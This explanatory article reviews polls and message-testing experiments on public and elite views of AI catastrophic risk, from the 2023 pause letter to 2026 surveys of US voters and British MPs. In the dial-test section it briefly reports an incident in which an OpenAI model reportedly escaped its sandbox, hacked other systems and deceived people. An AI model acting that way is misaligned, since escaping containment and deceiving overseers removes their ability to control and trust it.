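# Message testing of AI risk arguments on the public and on elites

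## What do polls show about public views of AI risk?

Message testing means showing people different arguments or wordings and measuring which ones shift opinion. Political campaigns and advertisers have long used it. Since 2023, pollsters, academics and advocacy groups have applied it to the claim that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe, including human extinction. Some advocacy groups want governments to slow or regulate AI development and others oppose this, but both need to know what the public already thinks before they try to change it. Most of the early evidence comes from ordinary opinion polls of Americans, and much of it concerns two short documents from the spring of 2023.

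In March of that year the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The letter, which became known as the pause letter, gathered over 33,700 signatures, according to *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*. In May the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research and advocacy group, published a one-sentence statement, signed by prominent AI researchers and company leaders, that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A person can consistently accept one and reject the other, because the letter calls for a specific action and the CAIS statement only makes a claim about priorities.

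### Polls, message tests and salience

An opinion poll records what people say they think, but not what persuaded them. If 59% of respondents agree with a statement, they may have held that view for years or formed it on the spot when the pollster asked. A message test is meant to measure persuasion by comparing how people respond after seeing different messages or none.

The comparison works only if the groups are alike in everything except the message, and random assignment is the dependable way to achieve that. If people choose what to read, those who already worry about AI will pick the article about AI danger, and researchers can't tell whether the article caused any of their worry.

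Suppose a researcher splits 1,000 people at random into two groups of 500. One group reads an argument about extinction and the other reads nothing. Afterwards 56% of the readers and 50% of the others agree that the government should regulate AI. The estimated effect is 6 percentage points, but luck in the draw also moves each group's figure. The usual 95% margin of error on the difference is

1.96 × √(0.50 × 0.50 / 500 + 0.56 × 0.44 / 500) ≈ 0.06,

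or about 6 points either way. The true effect could be close to zero or close to 12 points. With 2,000 people in each group the margin falls to about 3 points, and luck becomes a poor explanation for the same gap. Four times as many participants only halve the margin, which is why a serious test of several messages needs thousands of people.

Polls also differ in whether they measure support, which is the side a person takes on an issue, or salience, which is how high the person ranks that issue against others. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023), an overview of about 28 surveys from that year, reports high concern about AI and majority support for regulation, yet fewer than 1% of people named AI as the country's most important problem. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports on a poll of 3,008 registered voters, conducted for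 the magazine The Argument from 29 May to 3 June 2026. In that poll, 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI, but only 6% put AI among their top two issues. The Seismic Foundation, whose message research is covered in the next section, also found low salience. Politicians can safely neglect a widely held opinion if few people vote on it, so a large majority in a poll may put little pressure on them.

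### The pause letter

On 3 April 2023, within two weeks of the letter's release, the polling company YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 US adults about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. The pollsters told respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the letter, quoted the signatories' fear of "profound risks to society and humanity", and offered no counter-argument. Sixty-nine percent supported the pause (41% strongly, 28% moderately), 13% opposed it, and 18% were unsure.

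A poll question that presents only one side may sway respondents towards it. To check this, YouGov ran a small randomised experiment on 7–11 April. It gave each of 1,000 adult citizens one of three versions of the question: one with no arguments, the original, and one that added the critics' view that the letter overstated the risks and threatened valuable research. A few days later, Elsey and Moss (2023), in *US public opinion of AI policy and risk*, partly replicated the question for Rethink Priorities, a non-profit think tank that funded the work itself. They toned down the wording by saying only that "some" technology leaders had signed the letter, and they also included an opposing view.

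| Poll (April 2023) | What respondents read | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 20,810 adults | Signatories' fears | 69% | 13% |
| YouGov, a third of 1,000 citizens | No arguments | 57% | 22% |
| YouGov, a third of 1,000 citizens | Signatories' fears | 61% | 19% |
| YouGov, a third of 1,000 citizens | Fears and criticism | 60% | 20% |
| Elsey and Moss, 2,444 adults | Milder wording, both sides | 51% | 25% |

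YouGov concluded that the wording had little effect. That is reasonable for large effects, but with about 330 people per version, the margin of error on a difference between two versions is 7 or 8 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a small effect. Identical wording drew 69% support in one of the two YouGov polls and 61% in the other. That difference must come from something other than the wording: the switch from adults to citizens, the questions respondents had answered earlier in the survey, fading news coverage, or partly luck.

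Elsey and Moss thought that their more neutral framing might explain their lower figure. The answer options probably also contributed. Their respondents could choose a neutral position, and 20% did, while another 4% did not know. In YouGov's experiment, about 20% took neither side. Among respondents who took a side, support was 67% in the Rethink Priorities poll and 75% in YouGov's two-sided version, so the neutral option accounts for only part of the gap. The samples also differed. YouGov draws on its own panel and matches respondents to census data, while Elsey and Moss recruited from Prolific, a website where people take surveys for small payments, and set no quotas.

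To correct for that, they used multilevel regression and poststratification. They modelled how answers vary with age, sex, race, income, education, party and home state, predicted the answer of each type of person, and weighted the predictions by each type's share of the US population. This corrects for a sample with too many young graduates, for example, but not for differences the model leaves out, such as whatever inclines people to join Prolific. Still, support was at least twice as high as opposition on every version of the question that either organisation asked.

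The rest of the April poll makes that support look less intense. Most adults (72%) worried little or not at all about AI in their daily lives, and fewer than 10% worried a lot or more. About the effects of AI, 48% expected more good than harm and 31% expected the reverse. The poll also found that 70% thought a federal agency should regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines, while 21% did not. But when Monmouth University asked a very similar question in January, 55% were in favour and 41% against.

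Nine percent of respondents thought it at least moderately likely that AI would wipe out humanity within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years. When they had to pick the single most likely cause of human extinction, 4% chose AI and 42% nuclear war. YouGov's experimental poll, conducted in the same month, looks much more alarming, with 44% considering it at least somewhat likely that AI would end humanity and 46% at least somewhat concerned about it. YouGov set no time limit on the likelihood question, so respondents could have had the distant future in mind. Elsey and Moss pointed out that "concerned" is also hard to interpret, because people may be reporting how probable they find an outcome, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel.

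Another result in the same YouGov poll suggests that merely naming a threat raises concern about it. Before the pollsters mentioned any cause, 43% of respondents were concerned about the end of the human race. A larger share were later concerned about AI causing it, although AI is only one way humanity could end. AI ranked fifth of the nine possible causes listed, behind nuclear weapons, world war, pandemics and climate change.

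Concern about AI did not consistently match policy preferences across age groups, either. Adults under 30 were twice as likely as those over 64 to be concerned about AI ending humanity (60% versus 30%), but in the Rethink Priorities poll the oldest group appeared the most supportive of a pause.

### The CAIS statement

On 2–3 June 2023, days after CAIS released its statement, Rethink Priorities surveyed 2,407 US adults about it. The sample again came from Prolific, and Elsey and Moss weighted it as they had in April. They asked respondents, in random order, whether they agreed or disagreed with the statement and whether they supported or opposed it. An estimated 59% agreed, 26% disagreed and 12% were neutral, while 58% supported it, 22% opposed it and 18% were neutral.

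So the choice of verb barely changed the size of the majority, but it moved a few people from the negative side to the middle, possibly because some who think the statement is false or exaggerated see no harm in others acting on it. Neither format measures support for a policy. Elsey and Moss warned that people might endorse the statement but balk at the measures needed to treat AI as seriously as nuclear weapons, or reject the comparison but still support particular measures.

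The same respondents gave a percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The mean was 26%, but a minority with very high answers pulled it up. The median was 15%, the most common answer was around 1%, and an estimated 13% of adults would answer exactly zero. AI Impacts noted that another survey found a median of 1%. It argued that people's real view, if they have one, must be well below 15% because they rank several other dangers higher.

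To learn why a quarter of the public disagreed with the statement, Rethink Priorities recruited a fresh group of 1,101 people that summer and asked them to explain their answers in writing. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, the report on this August study, covers the 342 who disagreed. Two researchers sorted the comments by theme, and a comment could count under several:

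- Other priorities matter more: 36%
- AI will not cause extinction: 23.4%
- AI is not a threat yet: 21.6%
- Humans will keep AI under control: 8.8%
- AI brings benefits: 8.8%
- AI is not capable of such harm, for instance because it lacks feelings: 5%

Many of the objectors in the largest category disputed the comparison itself. "It's not nuclear war bad," one wrote. Others brought up climate change, which the CAIS statement does not mention. Younger objectors cited other priorities much more often than older ones (43.3% against 27.8%), though the researchers had not predicted this and wanted a larger study to confirm it. Many who dismissed extinction added that AI was dangerous in other ways, so disagreement with the statement is a poor measure of complacency about AI.

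These percentages describe only the people who disagreed, and the researchers did not weight them to match the population. David Moss, who wrote the report, also cautioned that the reasons people give may be rationalisations. People who dislike the statement for reasons they cannot identify will still give a reason when asked, and answering it might leave them just as opposed. Campaigners could respond to these objections by dropping the comparison with nuclear war or explaining why preparation has to begin early. Moss recommended running an experiment to test whether such changes would win anyone over.

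Later that summer, on 18–21 July, YouGov surveyed 1,001 voters for the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a new think tank. AIPI's *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches* reported 70% agreement with the CAIS statement, 11 points above the Rethink Priorities estimate. Differences between the surveys may explain the gap. AIPI surveyed voters rather than all adults and used a different panel. Its survey also asked about AI catastrophes, hacking and weapons, which could have made people more wary if any of those questions came before the CAIS item. These differences should be considered before attributing the rise to seven weeks of news or to the sponsor, which openly says that it wants to use polling to "pressure lawmakers to take action".

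The answer options may matter most. Rethink Priorities let people stay neutral, and among those in its June poll who took a side, 69% agreed (59 out of every 85). If AIPI's respondents could only agree or disagree, or if few of them chose a middle option, the two polls' results would be almost the same. This is a conjecture, because AIPI's announcement reports only the share who agreed.

The sponsor's influence is easier to see in the choice of questions. AIPI reported that 76% of voters believed AI "could eventually" threaten the existence of the human race, a claim so weak that someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand could accept it. AIPI did concede that AI was less salient than other political issues, which did not help its case. In 2024, critics made similar complaints about the sponsors and wording of polls on SB 1047, a California AI safety bill.

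### From 2025 to the warnings of September 2026

Rethink Priorities asked the same question about daily worry in April 2023 and in the second wave of its Pulse survey, which covered about 5,600 US adults between February and April 2025. The share who worried only a little or not at all fell from 72% to 56%. Rethink Priorities puts the probability that a randomly chosen adult from 2025 is more worried than one from 2023 at 59%, where 50% would mean no change. Most of the rise in worry had happened by the previous wave, in the summer of 2024, and the same probability for 2025 compared with 2024 is only 51%.

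Pulse also had about half its respondents rate several positions on AI from −3 to +3. Concern about bias and privacy averaged 1.4, the view that AI poses significant danger averaged 1.2, and the view that developers should speed up averaged −0.3. People who agreed with one of the positions expressing worry tended to agree with the others. The public does not seem to share the rivalry that has often existed between specialists who study present harms and those who study extinction.

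In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and accused it of "gambling with our lives". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published an essay urging the top American AI companies to cooperate on slowing down, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the idea (Landymore, 2026, *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*). Several national polls came out within weeks.

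The polling firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults for Politico on 13–15 September. According to the Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. News reports rounded the 63% total up to two-thirds. When asked to choose, 48% favoured pausing because AI is already "good enough", and 31% favoured continuing for the sake of the benefits. About half believed that AI leaders who warn of human extinction mean it, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

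Other pollsters gave respondents more options between those two positions. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and that most worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) covered a survey of 2,140 adults conducted on 24–28 September by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre. In that survey, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. NORC recruits its panel by randomly sampling households instead of letting volunteers sign up, so this poll is probably more representative of the country than most.

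On 30 September Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and that 86% would require companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. But more people were worried about humans using AI to do harm (52%) than about AI agents doing harm on their own (33%). Given four options for the pace of development, 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down.

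These numbers and those of 2023 don't show a trend, because the polls asked different questions. Put in sequence, they would have support for a halt falling from 69% or 51% in April 2023 to 48% and then 30% in September 2026, and fear of extinction rising from 22% to 63% and then 73%. But YouGov asked about a six-month pause, and Politico about a pause with no stated end. Quinnipiac offered "slow down" as an alternative to stopping, which Politico did not, and many people who would choose a pause over full speed presumably prefer to slow down when they can. The fear figures mix a probability within 50 years, a judgement about the size of a risk, and a feeling of concern. Someone who puts the odds at 2% could honestly give a calm answer to the first question and a worried answer to the last.

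The September polls also don't show how Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay affected opinion. Measuring that requires results for the same question from shortly before, and even then other news could explain a change. Quinnipiac had one suitable question. In September, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, which the pollsters described as little changed from March. Because the question is about everyday life, it is weak evidence about views on extinction, but the result doesn't support the idea that the warnings transformed how Americans see AI in general.

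YouGov has the longest series of identical poll questions on extinction, having repeatedly asked how concerned people are that AI will end the human race. In April 2023, 46% were concerned, and YouGov (2023) found 43% that November. A 2025 YouGov poll found that concern had increased since March of that year. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that by September 2026 concern had risen among liberals to 61%, from 42% in 2023, but had barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%.

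## Which arguments change the public's mind?

YouGov's series can't show which argument, if any, made liberals more worried about extinction. Since 2024 researchers have run several kinds of message test, which differ in what they can show. An experiment that measures beliefs can show that an argument changed people's minds, but not that they will act on it. In other tests, people only say which message they find most compelling, which doesn't show whether it changed their beliefs or will change what they do.

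### Changing estimates of the risk

In 2024 the research group AI Impacts tested ten arguments for AI risk on about 570 Americans. Its report *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four rounds of this "small and scrappy" survey, the main one with 500 participants. Participants first estimated how likely very advanced AI was to lead to human extinction or substantially disempower humanity. They then read one argument, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and gave their estimate again.

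In the main round, 65% of the 500 participants gave the same estimate twice, 20% (about 100 people) raised it and 15% (about 75) lowered it. The average rise was about 1.3 percentage points, in a sample whose estimates averaged 24%. If the arguments had no effect and people who changed their estimates were equally likely to raise or lower them, a gap at least that large between the two groups would still appear 6% or 7% of the time. The rise may be real, but this survey is weak evidence for it.

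The answer format also affected the results. Some participants typed a number, some moved a slider and some clicked a button for a range. Slider users changed their answers more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same spot twice. Button users gave lower estimates from the start, perhaps because a button marked "less than 1%" makes a low answer seem reasonable. To average the button answers, AI Impacts replaced each range with something like its geometric mean, which turns 1–5% into about 2% and 5–25% into about 11%. If someone's actual estimate rose from 4% to 6%, the averages would therefore count it as a rise of about 9 points.

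In the first round, AI Impacts listed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them. Estimates rose overall in the later rounds without counterarguments. AI Impacts thinks the counterarguments explain the difference. That is plausible, but the comparison is between separate small polls, not randomly assigned groups. If the explanation is right, one-sided tests will overstate the effect of any message that opponents are likely to answer in public.

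People's ratings of an argument are a poor guide to whether it changes their beliefs. One of the eleven texts was a dummy. AI Impacts introduced it as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but it only argued that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling, although it ranked third from last at raising their estimates.

Arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of control, for example through dangerous tools or the speed of change, raised estimates most. Arguments about AI as a rival species or a badly aligned agent came next. The appeal to expert opinion did worst. A reader commented that this argument gave 5% as an example of the experts' estimate, so people who had started higher may have lowered their estimates towards it. Only about 45 people read each argument in the main round, so the exact order could easily change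 if the test were repeated.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) provides much firmer evidence. It tests a common complaint about extinction warnings, that they draw attention away from harms AI already causes. Between February and June 2024, the two political scientists ran three randomised experiments on 10,800 people from Prolific, all Americans except for 1,500 Britons in the second experiment. One group read five news headlines, with opening text, about AI catastrophe. Other groups read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten all the headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the tone consistent across groups.

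The catastrophe headlines raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. A rise of 0.25 is equivalent to one reader in four moving up one step and the rest not moving. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the rise was 0.31. That is smaller relative to the scale, and it was no longer distinguishable from chance after a correction for the number of tests. The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. At the usual 5% threshold, three or four of them would appear true by chance even if all were false.

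The experiments produced different results on distraction. In the second, the catastrophe headlines lowered the rated impact of present harms by 0.42 points out of ten, as the critics would predict, though the result narrowly missed significance after correction. In the third and largest, the rating rose by 0.11 points. The published figures imply a margin of error of about 0.29 points on that estimate, so a fall of more than about 0.2 is unlikely. Hoes and Gilardi's conclusion that they found no consistent evidence of distraction seems fair for individual readers. But critics also worry about where legislators, funders and journalists focus their attention, which an experiment on readers' beliefs can't test.

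The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, a summary for the general public, emphasised that people worried much more about present risks than about future catastrophes. In the detailed ratings, participants thought existential harms much less likely than present ones but rated their impact, if they happened, about the same.

The way a story is told also affects how worried readers become. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports a study in which 1,794 people from the US, the UK and Australia rated their concern about AI risks before and after reading one of several stories. Every story raised concern, and stories about identifiable victims raised it more than statistical ones. The difference between the stories is more convincing than the overall rise. People who answer the same question before and after reading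 a worrying story can guess what the researchers expect, but that guess should affect readers of all the stories about equally.

People can become more worried without changing their policy views. Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave people forecasts that put the arrival of "transformative AI" anywhere from 2026 to 2060. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), the shorter timelines made respondents slightly more worried but did not significantly change their views on government safety nets.

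### Willingness to act

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, tried to measure action more directly, to help AI safety campaigners choose their messages. In a preregistered, randomised experiment it reported in March 2026, 3,467 British adults read about AI harms and then said how willing they were to do something about them. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest of all.

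An index like this ranks the harms and gives some idea of the distances between them. It doesn't mean that 14% of readers would act against extinction, or that the environmental text moved seven times as many people. More than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation by the end of the study, so at least some of the willingness was genuine. But that figure covers all participants, including those who would have signed without reading anything.

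In the Contentious Politics of AI Network's research, people worried most about AI-enabled warfare but were most willing to act on environmental harms, which topped the lab's action index. Perhaps people feel that they can fight a data centre near their town but can do little about a weapons programme. The network's *Monthly contestation updates* inferred from the concern about warfare that it was the most likely cause of protest. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*, a report on an AI protest in London, also suggested that autonomous weapons could help build a broader movement, and they may yet do so.

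Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. This is a correlation, because the study randomized what people read but not how angry they were. People already inclined to campaign may also get angry more easily, in which case making readers angrier would not turn them into campaigners.

Arguments that stir people's feelings may not change their policy views or behavior. In a climate study by Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026), AI-written letters from the future raised US parents' empathic concern for later generations but had no detectable effect on their support for climate policy or their donations.

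### Ranking messages with MaxDiff

The best-known American comparison of themes comes from the Seismic Foundation, a non-profit that wants the public to demand stronger action on AI risk. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) aimed to find out which messages would make people most likely to sign a petition or contact their representative. The researchers wrote 18 messages, three each on children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction, and surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20–21 October 2025.

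Their method was maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. Respondents saw four messages at a time, picked the most and the least compelling, and repeated this 15 times with different sets. Making people choose avoids a common problem with rating scales, on which many respondents give every message a high mark. Across the whole survey, each message appeared about

1,063 × 15 × 4 / 18 ≈ 3,543 times.

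A simple score for a message is the number of times people picked it as best minus the number of times they picked it as worst, all divided by the number of times it appeared. If respondents chose a message as best in 1,200 of its 3,543 appearances and as worst in 700, its score would be (1,200 − 700) / 3,543 ≈ 0.14. With so many appearances, chance would shift a score by only about 0.02 either way, or perhaps twice that because the same person judges each message several times. The ranking is therefore fairly precise, but interpreting it is harder.

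Every MaxDiff question produces one best pick and one worst pick, so the scores of all the messages average zero, and some must be negative however effective the messages are. Suppose three messages would raise the share of people who sign a petition by 12, 10 and 8 percentage points. If respondents ranked them correctly, the third would get a negative score despite its 8-point effect. Three messages with effects of 2, 0 and −2 points would produce the same ranking. MaxDiff can't distinguish these cases because it has no comparison group and records neither a change of mind nor an action. It also relies on people knowing what would persuade them, and the music argument in the AI Impacts survey is a reason to doubt that they do.

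Jobs ranked highest in Seismic's test, followed by children, with weapons of mass destruction in the middle. Inequality and mental health did poorly, and existential risk came last. The theme averages depend partly on which three sentences the researchers wrote for each theme. One message, about an AI therapist that left its user unsure what was real, lowered the mental health average, which would otherwise have been zero. Results varied least among the messages about children. Trippenbach and colleagues describe existential risk as the weakest theme "across all demographics", but in their more detailed results it was worst or second worst for most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

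Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons for its poor showing: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers they can't relate to themselves. They acknowledge that they inferred these reasons from research on other subjects and have not tested them on AI. Their own data fit the first reason badly, as death doesn't seem to put people off when they can picture who might die and how. Weapons of mass destruction are also a reminder of death, yet that theme did better than inequality and mental health. In focus groups, participants discussing harm to children kept returning to the suicides of two teenagers who had used chatbots, and global searches for "AI suicide" far exceeded those for "AI extinction".

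Personal relevance is a better explanation, since it fits the high scores for messages about jobs and children. But it does not explain why weapons of mass destruction scored higher than mental health and inequality, which are closer to most people's lives, or why the messages about children came second among people without children. The test did not measure whether respondents understood exponential growth, so it gives no reason to accept or reject that explanation.

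A simpler explanation is that people don't believe the threat is real. Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments thought existential harms were unlikely, though not minor. When Rethink Priorities asked people why they rejected the CAIS statement, many said that AI would not cause extinction or that other problems mattered more. If disbelief is the obstacle, campaigners need to show that the danger is plausible, and softer wording about death won't help much.

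Seismic also surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the US, the UK, France, Germany and Poland) in June 2025. Sixty percent were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs. Only 31% were confident that AI would benefit humanity. Among parents, 69% worried about their children forming a romantic relationship with an AI.

Seismic's analysts looked for likely supporters using 15 questions that asked people to place themselves between two opposite statements. They used principal component analysis to combine related answers into fewer, uncorrelated scales, then a Gaussian mixture model to sort respondents into 20 clusters with similar positions on those scales. From these they picked out groups whose members worry about AI and regularly take civic action. The "Tech-Positive Urbanites" are educated, use AI heavily and fear for their own jobs.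 The "World Guardians" are somewhat older and more affluent, and worry more about society than about themselves. Trippenbach and colleagues call both groups easy to mobilise, but the survey shows only that their members are worried and politically active. People who already sign petitions may still ignore one about AI, and the October message test was a separate survey of Americans.

### Dial tests and the Hugging Face incident

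In a dial test, participants turn a dial up or down as they listen to a speech or script, and researchers plot the group's average reaction second by second. This can show at which sentence approval drops, which a single rating at the end can't. Participants usually explain their reactions in a discussion afterward. However, the dial measures approval, and people can like a sentence without changing what they believe.

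The research firm Engagious combined dial tests with focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women on 28–29 July and 13 and 20 August 2026. The July script argued that catastrophic risks deserved concern because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned about them. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that liberals found this argument fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

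The full extent of the Hugging Face incident, named after a company that hosts AI models and data, emerged between the two rounds. According to Engagious, an OpenAI model escaped its "sandbox" (a sealed-off testing environment), hacked others and engaged in deception. Fortune (2026), apparently describing the same incident, reported that two models were involved and linked it to the letter in which more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development.

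In August, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a plain account of the incident, and it reports that the change had a "sizable persuasive effect". Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. It gave a real precedent for dangers that had sounded like speculation in July, and participants compared it with films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Terminator*.

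Besides adding the incident, the new script acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and it replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber, which had been poorly received, with the claim that AI is dehumanising. Any of these changes could have made the audience more receptive. So could differences between the July and August participants, since focus groups are small and a few outspoken members can sway the rest. Engagious publishes neither the number of participants nor the dial scores, so readers can't tell how large the "sizable" improvement was. The tests are a good reason to try the Hugging Face account in a proper experiment, but they can't show how much of the improvement it caused.

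In July, participants supported the six policies in the script, which included government testing of AI systems and a mandatory "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Conservatives preferred these specific measures to "more regulation" in general because they distrusted bureaucracy. If larger samples respond similarly, campaigners may not need to convince people of extinction risk to win their support for such rules, though getting them to treat the rules as urgent could be harder.

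Engagious also tested an optimistic script that argued against safety rules, and found it weak. Participants doubted its promises about health, food and the economy, and didn't see AI as an endlessly patient tutor for children. If the same team wrote both scripts, the optimistic one may have made a weaker case than AI companies would make for themselves.

### Do the results conflict?

Most of these findings don't conflict, because the studies measure different things. A headline can make AI catastrophe seem more possible, as it did for Hoes and Gilardi's participants, and still be chosen less often than a message about jobs when people pick the most compelling of four. Extinction came last in both the Seismic and Social Change Lab studies, which used different methods in different countries about five months apart. It was probably a poor theme for moving the general public to act in that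 period.

The findings on jobs are harder to reconcile. Jobs came first in Seismic's ranking but scored only 58 on Social Change Lab's index. Part of the explanation is that Seismic did not test environmental harms, the top theme in Britain. In Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups, participants cared about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. This may also help explain the gap, since people would then readily call a message about job loss compelling but do little about it. National differences could matter as well.

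Limited evidence suggests that appeals to authority persuade poorly. Expert opinion was the least effective argument in the AI Impacts survey, and executives' warnings failed with conservatives in Engagious's July 2026 research. Neither result shows that expert warnings are useless. Engagious tested warnings from company leaders, whose motives listeners may suspect, and its liberal participants were fairly receptive.

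The Hugging Face result is easiest to reconcile with the earlier studies when we consider its date. Seismic and Social Change Lab tested extinction when campaigners had mostly arguments and forecasts to offer. Engagious tested it after a real incident, and raised it only once its script had covered jobs, children and other familiar problems. Extinction may therefore have ranked low in 2025 and early 2026 more because campaigners lacked a concrete example than because of the subject itself. A randomised experiment could check this by giving one group the executives' warnings and another the Hugging Face account, with the rest of the script identical. It could then offer both groups a petition to sign and ask about their beliefs again a few weeks later.

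## Do the same arguments persuade officials and experts?

An experiment testing the Hugging Face account would be fairly easy to run on the general public but much harder to run on legislators, because a serious test needs thousands of people and the US Congress has only 535 voting members.

Officials are also hard to recruit. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of AI policy in US states, draws on committee reports instead of interviews for that reason, so the officials' personal views remain unknown. Those who do take part may guard their answers, since a remark about human extinction could end up in a newspaper. *Which information do politicians pay attention to?*, a field experiment, avoided this problem by emailing political candidates links about climate change and schools and recording who clicked. Candidates had no interviewer to impress, and the researchers did not hide who they were.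 However, the clicks measured only whether candidates paid attention to the material, so they can't show whether candidates agreed with it.

Most studies of elites survey what they already think. The few that test what persuades them have mostly measured outcomes other than belief in catastrophic risk.

### Local and state officials

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 524 elected officials from counties, municipalities and townships in 2022 and another 504 in 2023. The Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on catastrophic risks, paid for the surveys. Between the two surveys, the share who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%. It rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats.

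The margin of error on the overall change is about 6 points, so chance can't explain all of it. But different people answered each wave, and ChatGPT's release, the pause letter and heavy news coverage all came between the two waves. The surveys therefore can't show which of these, if any, changed officials' minds.

Officials also became more pessimistic about the long run. In 2022, 37% expected AI's overall effect on the US up to 2100 to be positive and 35% expected it to be negative. A year later, 22% expected a positive effect and 55% a negative one. But their expectations for 2025–2050 did not change significantly on any of the 17 specific impacts in the survey. These did not include extinction, and the closest was war between great powers, which 56% expected AI to make more likely.

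Hatz and colleagues included a small message test in the same survey. Before the question about 2100, randomly chosen officials read a prompt asking them to think about children born in their community, some of whom might still be alive that year. Their answers were 0.12 points more positive on a five-point scale than those of officials who did not see the prompt, a difference that chance could easily produce (95% interval −0.03 to 0.27). Worry for those children should have made answers more negative, but the interval suggests that anything more than a very small shift in that direction is unlikely. However, the prompt contained no argument about AI, so this is weak evidence about how officials would respond to a warning.

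*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes a much larger experiment with state legislators. In late 2021, the researchers worked with an AI think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the US. Some emails told a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. Others offered expert information with fact sheets, and a control group received only background on the think tank. The researchers recorded who clicked on the material or signed up for a webinar.

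Stories raised engagement by 30% relative to the control emails, and expert information did about as well. Emails about ethics worked as well as emails about economic competition, regardless of the legislator's party. *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, the preregistered paper on the experiment, describes the recipients as legislative offices, so some of the clicks may have come from staff. The experiment is good evidence about how to get an office's attention, but it predates ChatGPT and did not test whether anyone's views changed.

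### Members of Parliament

*Persuasion with Precision* (2026) is by Teneo, a consultancy that advises companies on communication. In January 2026, the polling firm Yonder surveyed 102 British MPs for Teneo, asking which argument against increasing the use of AI "would be most persuasive to MPs". Fraud and abuse came first with 31%. Another 29% chose unpredictable harms, the argument that AI is advancing faster than regulation and may do large-scale or irreversible damage. Together, these safety and security concerns accounted for 59% (figures are rounded), while 17% chose job losses. In a survey of 2,004 members of the public the next month, 47% named one of the same two concerns as AI's most important drawback.

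The MPs were guessing what would persuade other MPs, and guesses like these can be badly wrong. Teneo asked 502 technology professionals to predict which arguments the public and MPs would find most persuasive or worrying, and fewer than 2% got more than half of the six questions right. MPs presumably know their colleagues better than that. But for the questions about MPs, Teneo took the MPs' own guesses as the correct answers, so the exercise didn't measure what persuades MPs.

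Teneo did run a randomised experiment on the public. It split the 2,004 people into six groups of about 330. Five groups each read a different argument in favour of AI, and the sixth, the control group, read nothing. Support for increasing the use of AI was 45% in the control group and 56% in the group that read that AI would improve public services, especially the National Health Service. Teneo concluded that this was the only argument that changed people's minds.

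The 11-point gain has a margin of error of 7 or 8 points, so it is probably real, though it could be much smaller. The claim that only this argument worked is less certain. Support reached 52% among people who read that AI would make everyday life easier, and the groups were too small to reliably distinguish 52% from 56%. Readers rated the argument that AI can be developed safely as particularly credible and relevant, but it left support at 45%. As with the music argument in the AI Impacts survey, people's ratings of the argument poorly predicted its effect.

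MPs also favoured the health service argument, which 64% chose as the most persuasive of six claims about AI's benefits to society. Teneo presents this as agreement between politicians and the public, but the MPs only picked the argument from a list. Teneo also sells advice on persuasion, so it has a commercial interest in concluding that executives' instincts are unreliable.

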